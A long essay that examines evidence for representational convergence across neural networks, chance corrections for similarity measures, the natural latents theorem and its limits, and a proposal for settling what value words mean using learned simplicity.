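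One can't compare two networks' representations number by number, because the tenth number in one has no special connection with the tenth number in the other. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network represents as similar. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

1. Run the pictures through the vision model and the captions through the language model, and record the representations at one layer of each.
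2. For each picture, find the k other pictures with the most similar representations. These are its nearest neighbours.
3. Do the same for each caption.
4. Count how many of a picture's neighbours match its caption's neighbours, and divide by k.
5. Average the result over all n pairs.

In symbols, if N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two models, then

score = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

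For example, take k = 2 and a picture of a robin. If the vision model's nearest neighbours are a sparrow and a red ball, and the language model's are a sparrow and a worm, the robin contributes 0.5.

Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had more similar representations, while the weaker models differed from one another. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as similar belonged to pictures that the vision models represented as similar, although it had never processed a picture. More detailed captions also increased the match.

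The highest score between vision and language models was 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that two unrelated representations score k/(n − 1) on average, which is about 0.01 for k = 10 neighbours and n = 1,024 pairs. A score of 0.16 therefore means that a picture and its caption share an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten, well above the 0.1 expected by chance, though most of their neighbours still differ.

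### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three explanations for this agreement. As the number of tasks grows, fewer representations work well for all of them, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks can compute more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Finally, networks favour simple ways of fitting their data, and on this account larger networks favour them more strongly, so they arrive at the same simple solution instead of different complicated ones.

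The third explanation would connect convergence with learned simplicity, but a shared bias can produce agreement on the wrong property. For example, all four types of network learned to sort images by the digit and ignore the photograph beside it. The first explanation also depends on who sets the tasks. Huh and colleagues accept that a system built for a single purpose may do best with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

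They also work out what networks would converge to in an idealised case. Consider a network that learns to tell whether two observations were made close together in time. Its best representation f satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a given b) / P(a)] + constant

The left side measures how similar the representations of a and b are. On the right, P(a given b) is the probability of observing a near b, and P(a) is the probability of observing a overall. If sand appears near half of all views of the sea but in only a tenth of views overall, the ratio is 5, and the network represents sand and sea as similar. If every type of observation corresponds one-to-one with events in the world, photographs and sentences have the same co-occurrence probabilities, so networks trained on either end up with the same similarities.

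This result makes some progress with green and grue. One sensor might report "green" or "blue" and another "grue" or "bleen", with both also reporting whether it is before or after t. Their reports match one-to-one, so networks trained on either would learn the same similarities. If leaves stay green, a green leaf just before t is usually followed by a green leaf just after it, and both networks would represent the two as similar. The choice of colour words makes no difference here, though it did for description length. But the data must extend past t, and the result doesn't apply to cases beyond the end of the data.

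There is some evidence that real networks behave like this. Huh and colleagues calculated similarities between colours from how often they appeared together in small photographs, and compared the results with colour similarities in language models. Both roughly matched the similarities people perceive, even though the language models had learned about colours only from text.

But co-occurrence depends on where the data come from. In a collection of photographs taken only at the beach, the sea might appear in 90% of pictures whether or not they show sand. The ratio is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so sand and sea are not associated in that collection. The naturalness of being sand can't depend on where the photographs were taken. So two networks that converge on the statistics of the same collection may not have converged on anything more general.

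### Correcting for chance

The evidence for convergence also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Besides counting neighbours, they use global measures, which compare the similarities between all pairs of inputs. The most popular is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Gröger and colleagues show that larger networks can get higher CKA scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

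Two networks' representations can get a high similarity score by chance for two reasons. The first is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. Even if two representations consist of independent random numbers, their CKA score rises as the width grows relative to the number of inputs. The second is depth. Researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average.

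To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their pictures, then repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. They do this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score s becomes

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Suppose two large networks score 0.40 with a shuffled threshold of 0.35, while two small networks score 0.30 with a threshold of 0.23. The corrected scores are 0.08 and 0.09, so the small networks are slightly more alike than the large ones.

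They applied this correction to 204 pairs of one language model and one vision model. The correlation between a pair's CKA score and the ability of its language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

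Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that random numbers are a good model of why wider networks look more alike. A wider network can represent different attributes along directions that overlap less, which could make its representations truly more similar to those of other networks. This may well be right, but it doesn't undermine the correction. Shuffling the captions leaves each network's representations unchanged, so the threshold doesn't rely on treating them as random numbers.

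Bangachev and colleagues also suggest why an object might have the same neighbours in different networks even when the distances differ. On their model, every network represents an object by a few attributes. Each network gives a robin the same attributes but weights them differently. Two objects that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in every network, but the distance between them varies. Their explanation is close to Lewis's idea that things are alike because they share natural properties. However, the evidence comes partly from sparse autoencoders, which can return gerrymandered features.

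The same study also found that language models and text-embedding models agreed more about common words than about rare ones. The pattern suggested that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of its frequency, so a word a hundred times rarer has ten times as much noise. This is less encouraging for a detector of naturalness, because agreement partly measures how often people mention something, and the word for a more natural kind can be the rarer one, as "electron" is rarer than "chair".

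### Neighbours without distances

Unlike CKA, the shared-neighbour score considers only nearby items and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests these two differences separately, using a measure that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances. The measure is based on the minimum spanning tree. A tree is built for each network by linking the two closest items, then the next closest pair, and so on, skipping any pair already connected through earlier links. With 1,024 items, the tree is complete after 1,023 links. The score is the fraction of links that appear in both networks' trees.

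After correction for chance, all 204 model pairs scored above the threshold, and scores generally rose with model size. The score also correlated closely with the shared-neighbour score, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure.

However, the two measures are less independent than they sound. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Two items share a link if each is the other's nearest neighbour, so 1,024 items have at least 512 nearest-neighbour links, just over half of the links in the tree. A high correlation between the scores is therefore unsurprising. The rest of the tree contains information about how clusters connect, but the result is weaker evidence about large-scale structure than the word "global" suggests.

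You and colleagues then required distances to match as well. They rescaled the distances in each network and gave every shared link a credit of

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ)

where d_X and d_Y are its rescaled lengths in the two networks. (This τ is a setting, unrelated to the threshold above.) A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The table shows how much of each original score was left, along with the credit that a link gets if its two lengths differ by 10%.

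| τ | Credit for a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.007% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall because the test was stricter. The drop in larger models' advantage is more informative. If networks were converging on exact distances, larger models should have kept that advantage when the test measured distances. They mostly didn't, and the result was similar for video and text.

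Agreement about neighbours would be enough to show that a robin is more like a sparrow than like a saw, but not to rank properties by naturalness. Dorr and Hawthorne consider a view on which two things are similar to the extent that the properties they share are natural and those that divide them are not. Suppose there are only ten possible kinds of thing. Their similarities can be described with 45 numbers, one for each pair of kinds, but there are 1,024 properties to score. Many different assignments of naturalness would presumably fit the same 45 numbers, so even networks that agreed on every distance would leave most of the ranking open.

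### Information that models share but barely use

A property may recur in many networks without having any effect in them. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a case of this in language models. They gave 14 models 800 problems on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and later added two larger models. For each model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether it would answer correctly. They then tested each classifier on other models.

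The transferred classifiers were right 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always giving the more common answer (62.9%), although the improvement appeared in most pairs of models. When Usama and Chang removed the part of the internal activity that predicted correctness, only 1.5% of the answers changed. That figure comes from the five problems that all 14 models had solved, so it means little by itself. On the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved, 5.5% of answers changed.

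They conclude that the models share information about correctness without using it much. A more mundane explanation is that the classifiers detect hard questions. Students can often tell that a question is hard, but this doesn't help them answer it. The same questions were hard for many of the models, so a difficulty classifier would transfer between models, and removing what it detects would change few answers. The experiment still shows that shared information can have little effect on what models do, but not that this is true of information about dogs or distances.

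They also compared the models' representations as a whole, which were more similar for problems that most of the models failed (CKA 0.897) than for problems that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. The representations were also much more similar in the earlier layers (0.875), which mainly process the question, than in the later layers (0.274), which produce the answer. These scores aren't corrected for chance, so their size is hard to interpret. But chance probably doesn't explain the difference between hard and easy problems, because the two groups were about equally large and involved the same models.

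The most awkward result for the Platonic hypothesis is that untrained models with random weights were more alike than trained ones, with an average CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Chance could have inflated the CKA scores somewhat, but the untrained models also shared 59% of their five nearest neighbours, compared with 44% for the trained models and less than 1% expected by chance. Two similar questions enter an untrained network as similar strings of tokens, and networks of similar design can preserve that similarity without training. Researchers should therefore compare a high score with the score of untrained networks before attributing it to learning about the world.

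### What a shared state represents

Even if trained networks agree because of learning, Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that the agreement can't tell us what the networks represent. They rely on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. If a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog also occurs when they see a horse on a dark evening, we want to say that the state represents dogs and that the person has mistaken a horse for a dog. But the state occurs in response to both dogs and horses in bad light, so it might instead represent the property of being either a dog or a horse in bad light, in which case the person made no mistake.

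Agreement among more networks doesn't settle what a state represents. If five networks all have a state that responds to dogs and to horses at dusk, their neighbours may match perfectly, yet "dog" and "dog or horse at dusk" fit all five equally well. The state also goes with a certain pattern of light reaching the eye or camera, so agreement doesn't settle whether it represents the animal or the light. Experimenters can settle some of this by showing the networks a good picture of a dog when there is no dog. But they can't find out which responses are errors by comparing neighbours, because the comparison treats all responses alike.

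Lewis's answer to the disjunction problem is that being a dog is more natural than the disjunction and so more eligible. We can't use this answer with a detector based on agreement. The detector is supposed to identify natural properties by checking which ones recur in many thinkers, and we can't check that without already knowing which property each thinker has in mind.

Landau and Keren recommend looking at function instead. On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it is supposed to respond to, given how it came to exist. A frequent objection uses Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theories its thoughts would not be about anything. Nicholas Shea replies that its states could come to represent things once it had learned from success and failure. This makes the approach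 usable for networks, which are trained but did not evolve.

Two networks could then agree completely and still represent different things. Suppose a farmer trains one network to find dogs and another to find animals that attack lambs, and on this farm both end up responding to dogs and the occasional fox. Responding to the fox is a mistake for the first network but not for the second. To tell the two representations apart, one would have to identify the relevant state in each network, find out what later parts of the network do with it, and check how it contributed to success in training. Landau and Keren do not deny that networks converge on useful statistical structure, but they dispute the inference from that convergence to a single underlying reality.

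That criticism of the strong reading of the hypothesis is fair, but agreement can still be useful to a detector. If all five networks draw the same boundary around dogs and a few foxes, either the boundary reflects something in the world or the networks share some other source for it.

### Shared data and shared designs

The obvious common source is people, who chose what to photograph for the Wikipedia pictures and wrote the captions to describe them. A vision model and a language model may agree on such material because both have learned from human choices. Huh and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs of objects, could be joined to one trained on photographs of places and still work well. They take it to show that different data sets lead to similar representations. But in both collections, people had photographed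 human-sized things and sorted the pictures into human categories.

Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would make the data more varied, but it wouldn't remove the common source, since people chose the instruments, the resolution and the subjects. There is also a bias in what researchers report, because they can easily recognise an edge detector in several networks and dismiss a unit that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars as a curiosity. In discussing their own hypothesis, Huh and colleagues raise the related worry that engineers often want systems to reason as people do, and favour designs that suit the available computer chips.

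Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025), whom Usama and Chang cite, identify overlap in data sets and tasks as a cause of similarity between models. The structure of the world may also contribute, since photographs of dogs resemble one another partly because dogs do. Both explanations predict agreement on the data that researchers normally use, so that agreement can't distinguish between them.

The design of the networks matters as well. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. Each network received its images through a different ready-made vision model, but the part that made the predictions always had the same design. During training, networks whose vision models were transformers mostly came to share more neighbours with a chosen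 reference network. The one that used a ResNet, an older convolutional design, remained dissimilar to the reference network.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference in design. However, the ResNet version also performed much worse, succeeding in 26% of attempts at the pushing task, against 90% for the reference network. Weak networks tend to differ from strong ones anyway, so the experiment can't separate the effect of design from that of ability. It does rule out the simple explanation that the networks converged only because they preserved similarities already present in their vision models. Agreement usually dropped at the start of training, when the predicting part first transformed its inputs, and then often rose again.

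Models can also be compared with the human brain, a learner of a very different design. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that compared brain scans with language models and related systems. In most of them, researchers presented the same material to people and to a model, then tested how well a weighted sum of the model's activity predicted the scans. Larger models generally predicted the scans better. But in one study, this advantage shrank or reversed when researchers compared each model with an untrained one of the same width. In another, models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear, predicted the scans almost as well as models trained on billions.

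López-Cardona and colleagues read the evidence as broadly favourable to the Platonic hypothesis. The evidence makes a shared design less likely to be the whole explanation, since brains are not transformers. But it can't rule out shared data as an explanation, because language models learn from sentences that human brains produced.

### How much five models are worth

Agreement between networks is much stronger evidence that a property is natural if the networks are independent. Suppose that a network represents a property prominently with probability 0.9 if the property is natural and 0.3 if it isn't. Finding the property in one network multiplies the odds that it is natural by 0.9/0.3 = 3. Finding it in five independent networks multiplies the odds by 3⁵ = 243, but if four of the networks always repeat the result of the first, finding it in all five multiplies the odds by only 3.

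Someone who starts with a 10% chance that the property is natural has odds of 1 to 9. Agreement among five independent networks would raise those odds to 27 to 1, or about 96%, but if the networks were fully dependent, their agreement would raise the odds only to 1 to 3, or 25%.

Real networks are somewhere in between. Suppose that with probability c a common influence gives all five networks the same result, and that otherwise they are independent. The odds are then multiplied by

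[0.9c + 0.9⁵(1 − c)] / [0.3c + 0.3⁵(1 − c)]

| Probability of a common influence (c) | Effect of five agreeing networks on the odds |
|---|---|
| 0 | × 243 |
| 1% | × 110 |
| 10% | × 19 |
| 50% | × 4.9 |
| 100% | × 3 |

A 10% chance of a common influence (c) removes most of the evidence, and adding networks doesn't restore it. At that value of c, agreement among twenty networks multiplies the odds by only about 7, less than agreement among five does. Twenty independent networks would all find a natural property only 12% of the time, so agreement among all twenty is a sign of a common influence.

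Even a factor of 3 may be too high for properties that people already have words for. If people write about furniture constantly, nearly every language model will represent it, whether or not it is a natural category. The probability of agreement is then about 0.9 in both cases, so agreement doesn't change the odds that furniture is natural. The existence of the word might still be evidence of naturalness, but that evidence comes from one species, and agreement between the models adds nothing to it.

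### Separating shared data from a shared world

A simulation would allow a cleaner test, because its designers would know which kinds of thing it contained. They could fill it with several species of animal whose members look and behave alike for reasons built into the simulation, then record it in many different ways. One group of networks would learn from recordings that all followed the same rule for what to film, and a second group from recordings that followed different rules. Agreement about the species should be about the same in both groups if it came from the simulated world, but lower in the second group if it came from the selection of data.

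The designers should also plant some false categories. For instance, they might film owls and frogs only at night and beside water, so that the two nearly always appear together in the recordings even though the simulation treats them as unrelated. If networks trained on these recordings group owls with frogs as readily as owls with owls, their agreement is no guide to the simulated kinds. The experiment would also replace the invented figures above with estimates. The rate at which networks find the real species would replace the 0.9, and the rate at which they find the planted categories would replace the 0.3. Comparing networks within and between the groups would show how dependent the networks are on one another.

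To test the influence of design, researchers should train transformers, convolutional networks and other kinds of learners on the same recordings until they all predict equally well. Otherwise an effect of ability could be mistaken for an effect of design, as may have happened with the ResNet. Comparing untrained copies of each network would show how much agreement the inputs produce without any learning.

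The test with bats, mice and birds could use recordings of real animals, with separate networks trained on data from ordinary cameras, heat sensors and microphones. If all the networks grouped bats with mice, the peculiarities of one sensor could not easily explain the agreement. But people would still choose where to put the equipment and what triggers it, and those choices affect which animals are recorded. For example, a camera triggered by warm, moving objects will record mammals and birds more readily than frogs.

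## When different learners must share the same variables

Agreement among trained networks may depend on who placed the cameras that recorded their training data. A proof that learners must agree would avoid this problem, at least for learners that meet its assumptions. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and David Lorell have proved a theorem of this kind. It gives conditions under which one learner's variable must be implicit in the model of any other learner that makes the same predictions and divides the world into the same parts.

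### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem came out of Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction is a short summary of a complicated system. Wentworth's hypothesis is that our universe allows good summaries, and that many different minds, human and artificial, come to use the same ones. *Natural Abstractions* (Jenner, Lang and Chan, 2023) separates two claims within the hypothesis. The first is that most cognitive systems learn similar abstractions, and the second is that these abstractions consist of redundant information, which many parts of a system carry at once.

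A turning gear illustrates the second claim. Anyone can work out how fast it turns from a small patch anywhere on it, using the average velocity of the atoms there and their distance from the axle. But they can't work out the velocity of a single atom from a patch on the far side of the gear. Redundant information should also be the useful kind. A mouse running from a cat needs to track where the cat is heading, but not how each hair moves, because noise drowns out the effects of single hairs before they reach the mouse.

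The first claim is less exact than the theorem. The word "most" makes it hard to refute, since any two systems that fail to share an abstraction could be exceptions.

### Mediation and redundancy

A latent variable, or latent, is something a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, as a doctor explains a rash and a fever by an infection. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who explain the same two observations, X₁ and X₂, with possibly different latents. A latent Λ is natural over X₁ and X₂ if it meets two conditions:

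- Mediation: once Λ is known, the parts are independent, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of four random digits, each 0 or 1, and both strings always start with the same two digits. X₁ might be 0111 and X₂ 0100. The shared pair, here 01, is a natural latent Λ. Each string contains it, and someone who knows it learns nothing more about one string from the other. If Λ were only the first digit, the strings would still share the second, and mediation would fail. If Λ were the shared pair plus the third digit of X₁, nobody could work out that third digit from X₂, and redundancy would fail.

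Few real systems meet both conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a close approximation is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. A thermometer in any fairly large region gives nearly the same reading, and once we know the temperature, we can infer almost nothing more about the molecules in one region from those in a distant one.

### The proof

Let R be a variable that one can work out from either part, and let M be any variable that makes the parts independent. The theorem is that M determines R.

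For a fixed value of M, let p be the probability that R has some value r. Since R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂), the events f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r each have probability p, and one occurs exactly when the other does. The probability that both occur is therefore p. But the parts are independent once M is fixed, so this probability is also p². Therefore p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Since this holds for every value r, fixing M leaves no uncertainty about R.

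If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's satisfies mediation, then Alice's can serve as R and Bob's as M, so Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, however strange his model is. If Bob's latent is also natural, each is a function of the other, and they differ only in how they label the same possibilities.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that no condition weaker than redundancy guarantees that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. Bob could use a complete copy of X₁ as his latent. This satisfies mediation, because once he has that copy, X₁ adds no information about X₂. He could also use X₂. For her latent to be a function of his in both cases, Alice must be able to work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

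The theorem also holds approximately. Let ε_med be the number of bits of information that the parts still share once M is known, and let ε_red be the largest number of bits of uncertainty about R that remains after seeing one part. Then

uncertainty about R given M ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a short proof using shared information. The proof splits the uncertainty about R given M into the part X₁ would remove and the part it would leave. The part left is at most ε_red. The part removed is at most the information X₁ and X₂ share given M, which is ε_med, plus the uncertainty X₂ leaves about R, which is at most another ε_red.

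### A coin flipped two thousand times

Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin whose bias (its probability of landing heads) is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times and records the results as X₁, then flips it another 1,000 times and records those as X₂.

The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent given the bias. For a roughly fair coin, each half determines the bias only to within about 0.03 either way. For example, if the first half had 520 heads, we would estimate a bias between about 0.49 and 0.55.

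The majority result, heads or tails, comes much closer to satisfying redundancy. The first half determines its own majority, and the second half nearly always has the same one unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Such biases make up 6% of the range, and for them the second half leaves up to one bit of uncertainty about the first half's majority. That suggests an average of roughly 0.06 bits, and the exact calculation gives 0.058. By the theorem, knowing the bias must therefore leave at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority. Counting the two halves separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first half leaves no uncertainty about its own majority.

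Neither variable is a natural latent, though. The exact bias has endless decimals, which no finite record can determine, and the majority leaves out most of what the halves have in common. If the first half has 900 heads, the second will have about 900 too, which "mostly heads" doesn't convey. By a rough calculation, the halves share 3.9 bits of information.

| Variable | Bits the halves still share once it is known | Largest uncertainty after seeing one half, in bits |
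|---|---|---|
| Exact bias | 0 | unlimited |
| Which tenth of the range the bias is in | about 1 | about 0.3 |
| Majority in the first half | about 2.9 | 0.058 |

*Approximately deterministic natural latents* treats the bias of a die "to reasonable precision" as a natural latent over two batches of rolls. The middle row shows the resulting errors for a coin. Rounding the bias more finely reduces the first error but increases the second. More flips allow finer rounding, but the lowest achievable total error stays about the same, because the errors depend only on how the width of the rounding intervals compares with how precisely one half of the flips determines the bias. That total does become a smaller fraction of the information the halves share, which is about 5.5 bits with 10,000 flips in each half.

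### Whether grue can get back in

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and to agree on what the two parts are.

Let X₁ be the colour of an emerald observed before t, and X₂ the colour of one observed after t. Alice is sure that the two have the same colour, but thinks green and blue equally likely. Their shared colour is then a natural latent. If Bob makes the same predictions in terms of "grue" and "bleen", his "grue first, bleen second" means the same as Alice's "green". The choice of colour words makes no difference, as in Huh and colleagues' idealised case.

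But someone who expects all emeralds to be grue makes a different prediction about the second emerald, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Assuming shared predictions excludes the person Goodman was worried about without giving any reason to think that person is wrong.

The division into parts is a bigger problem. Suppose that Carol makes the same predictions as Alice but divides the situation into "the colour of the first emerald" and "whether the second matches the first", which together carry exactly the same information as Alice's parts. Since the emeralds are certain to match, Carol's parts are independent. The only natural latent over them is a constant, which carries no information, so the colour that emeralds have is no longer natural.

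Jenner and colleagues make the same objection with two particles on a line that are always both to the left or both to the right of some point. Their positions share information about which side they are on. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and this description has no such redundancy.

A strange enough division into parts can also make any property natural. For any property G of an object, one part can be whether the object is G, and the other can be the object's complete state. Either part is enough to work out whether the object is G. Once that is known, the first part is fixed and so can't depend on the second. G is therefore an exact natural latent over these parts, whether G is being green, being grue or one of the 2¹⁰²⁴ selections from types of particle.

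Wentworth replied that causes in our universe act locally, which strongly favours dividing it into regions of space and time. Jenner was not persuaded, since a centre of mass and a set of distances are also a reasonable description of many particles. Still, locality excludes both tricks above, because "whether the second matches the first" is not the state of any one region, and "whether the object is G" overlaps with the object's complete state.

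The theory of natural latents assumes that the right parts are regions of space and time, rather than regions defined by some grue-like substitute for distance. Lewis would have accepted this assumption, since he counted distances in space and time among the perfectly natural relations. Loewer's package deal needed a similar assumption about positions and motions. The theory therefore depends on some relations already being natural, but this modest assumption about distance lets it reach verdicts about things like temperature.

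Choosing the division by compression instead can select exactly the one over which the interesting natural latent disappears, because it penalises redundancy between parts. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) scores a division of experience by how many more bits it takes to describe the parts separately than together, and treats a low excess as the sign of a natural division. Carol's division beats Alice's on this measure. Describing the two colours separately takes two bits, although the pair contains only one. Describing "the colour of the first" takes one bit, and "the second matches" takes none.

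### Comparison with Lewis's ranking

Natural latents handle possible layers beneath quarks better than Lewis's count of connectives does. If quarks turned out to have parts, the definition of temperature in fundamental terms would get longer, but regions of a gas would still share a temperature and would still be independent given that temperature, because neither condition is stated in terms of microphysics. The arbitrary selections of particle types also lose their advantage, because learning that one particle belongs to such a selection normally reveals nothing about particles elsewhere.

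However, the two conditions don't rank properties by naturalness. A variable meets them to some degree over a particular pair of parts, and a small error doesn't show that the variable is very natural. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, point out that a constant satisfies redundancy perfectly and misses mediation only by the amount of information the parts share. A constant is therefore an almost perfect natural latent over two unrelated things, such as a gas on Earth and a gas on Mars.

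The conditions also pick out everything that two parts share, as a single bundle. For example, you can tell from either the left or right half of a cat that the animal is a cat, but you can also tell its size, age and coat colour, so knowing the species alone doesn't make the halves independent. The natural latent is the species, size, age and colour together. Such a bundle can be described in many ways. For a gear, "speed and temperature" contains the same information as "speed plus temperature, and speed minus temperature", in any fixed units. Jenner and colleagues note that the hypothesis needs a roughly discrete set of abstractions that includes speed and temperature but excludes their mixtures, and that the mathematics doesn't separate them. Autoencoders had a similar problem when they recovered the same plane in every run but with different axes.

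The two theories disagree about the properties Lewis ranks as most natural. The exact state of one particle at one moment is as natural as anything on his view, but nobody can recover it from a distant region. The theories agree better if the parts are times instead of places, because a conserved quantity such as mass or electric charge is the same early and late. But by the same reasoning, Kepler's quantities are sometimes better natural latents than Newton's. If small disturbances make it impossible to predict where on its ellipse a planet will be in the distant future, the shape of the ellipse is still recoverable from both early and late observations, while the force at a given moment isn't.

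A reader of the 2023 critique raised another difficult case, the number three. A rug, a sweater and a bottle are three things, but none of them alone indicates the number. Being a triangle raises the same problem if the parts are the sides, since one side could belong to a square. So if a property fails the conditions under one division into parts, that is only weak evidence that it is unnatural, and it is unclear which division would suit numbers.

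### What a learner can find

Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only what information Bob's model contains. Jenner and colleagues use the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling method that is easy to carry out and practically impossible to undo. If Bob stores a scrambled version of Alice's latent, hers is a function of his, but nobody could calculate it in practice. Similarly, if Bob keeps a complete copy of X₁, his model contains the natural latent even if he never uses it. Wentworth agreed that the theory needed a fuller account of how minds encode abstractions. The 2025 theorem doesn't provide one, although it does address another objection in the critique, that earlier results held only at infinite distances.

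Parity shows that a variable can be fully determined by the data and still be very hard to learn. Suppose that two rows of 101 switches always have the same parity and are otherwise random. Anyone can work out the parity from either row, and given the parity, neither row provides any more information about the other. Parity is therefore an exact natural latent, yet standard training almost never finds it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a network that misses the parity also misses the one bit of information that each row contains about the other, and so doesn't make the same predictions as Alice. But it means that natural latents are not always easy to learn, and that two ordinary networks could agree with each other while both missing one.

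Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect learners to find natural latents more often than that. A natural latent is the smallest summary of one part that keeps everything relevant to the other, so a system that can pass along only limited information has some incentive to use it. The 2023 critique found no theorem showing that training or evolution selects for such variables, and this informal argument doesn't prove that they do.

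### An easier condition to check

An older definition of natural latents had a weaker redundancy condition, which is easier to look for in data. It required only that, once you know either part of the data, the other part adds almost no information about the latent. Suppose a cold room both fogs your mirror and gives you goose pimples. After looking at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know the temperature. Temperature therefore qualifies as a "stochastic" natural latent under the weaker condition. The stricter definition would pick out something coarser, such as whether the room is cold enough to fog the mirror.

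*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* suggests finding the weaker, stochastic sort by searching a data set for three variables where conditioning on any one makes the other two independent. The post also offers a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists approximately, a deterministic one does too, with errors at most about nine times as large. Harwood and Gillen tried to improve this bound but found that one step in the proof could produce unlimited error.

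In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, developed with language models and checked by computer. It shows that the errors grow by a factor of at most 1,771. Readers soon reduced this bound to 96, and one showed that the true factor is at least about 1.95. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, a factor of 96 guarantees a strict one with an error below 0.96 bits, which is almost worthless for a yes-or-no variable, while a factor of 2 would guarantee an error below 0.02 bits.

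### Tests in trained models

Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as mainly empirical, and the 2023 critique complained that nobody had run a major test. Several experiments now bear on whether different systems share abstractions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) measured how much of a concept one language model could convey to another with the best possible message. Of 1,270 concepts from eight creative and qualitative fields, most either transferred already or seemed likely to as models grow, though some did neither. *SharedSAE* (2026) fitted a single dictionary of features to four language models. One label suited all four models for 88 of the 90 features examined, but the method had rewarded features for being shared.

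The evidence on whether humans belong to the same group is less favourable, at least for abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of association that people and 21 language models produced for concepts. For abstract concepts, even the strongest models correlated with people at only about 0.37, while groups of people correlated with each other at about 0.92. The models also resembled one another. This may be weaker evidence against shared variables than it seems, because the theorem predicts that learners' variables are translatable, not that they prompt the same associations. Two people can both understand "justice" although one thinks of courtrooms and the other of playgrounds.

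None of these experiments tests for mediation or redundancy. Researchers could do so directly by dividing photographs or recordings into separate regions, searching for variables that come close to meeting both conditions, and checking whether networks trained on the undivided data represent and rely on those variables. They could also plant a shared parity in the data, which networks should miss even though it meets both conditions perfectly. Measuring how simple a natural latent has to be before networks reliably find it would show how far the theorem applies to real learners.

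## Using learned simplicity to settle what value words mean

No equation or biological classification shows which property "wrong", "fair" or "cruel" stands for. A detector of eligibility would still be useful for such words if it could predict how they apply to cases nobody has judged yet. People's judgements about familiar cases, combined with a preference for simple properties, are meant to settle the unfamiliar ones.

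### The extension procedure

For "wrong", the procedure would go like this:

1. Collect people's judgements about whether each of many described acts is wrong.
2. List the properties that "wrong" might stand for.
3. Score each property by adding the bits needed to record the judgements it fails to match to the bits needed to specify the property to a trained network.
4. Apply the property with the lowest score to new cases.

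The score balances use and eligibility as Lewis does, but measures eligibility by learned complexity instead of length of definition. Suppose people have judged a thousand thefts, all of physical objects. "Takes something without consent" and "takes a physical object without consent" both fit every judgement. If the network needs 40 bits for the broader property and 55 for the narrower one, the broader one scores better, so copying a recording of someone's voice without consent counts as wrong.

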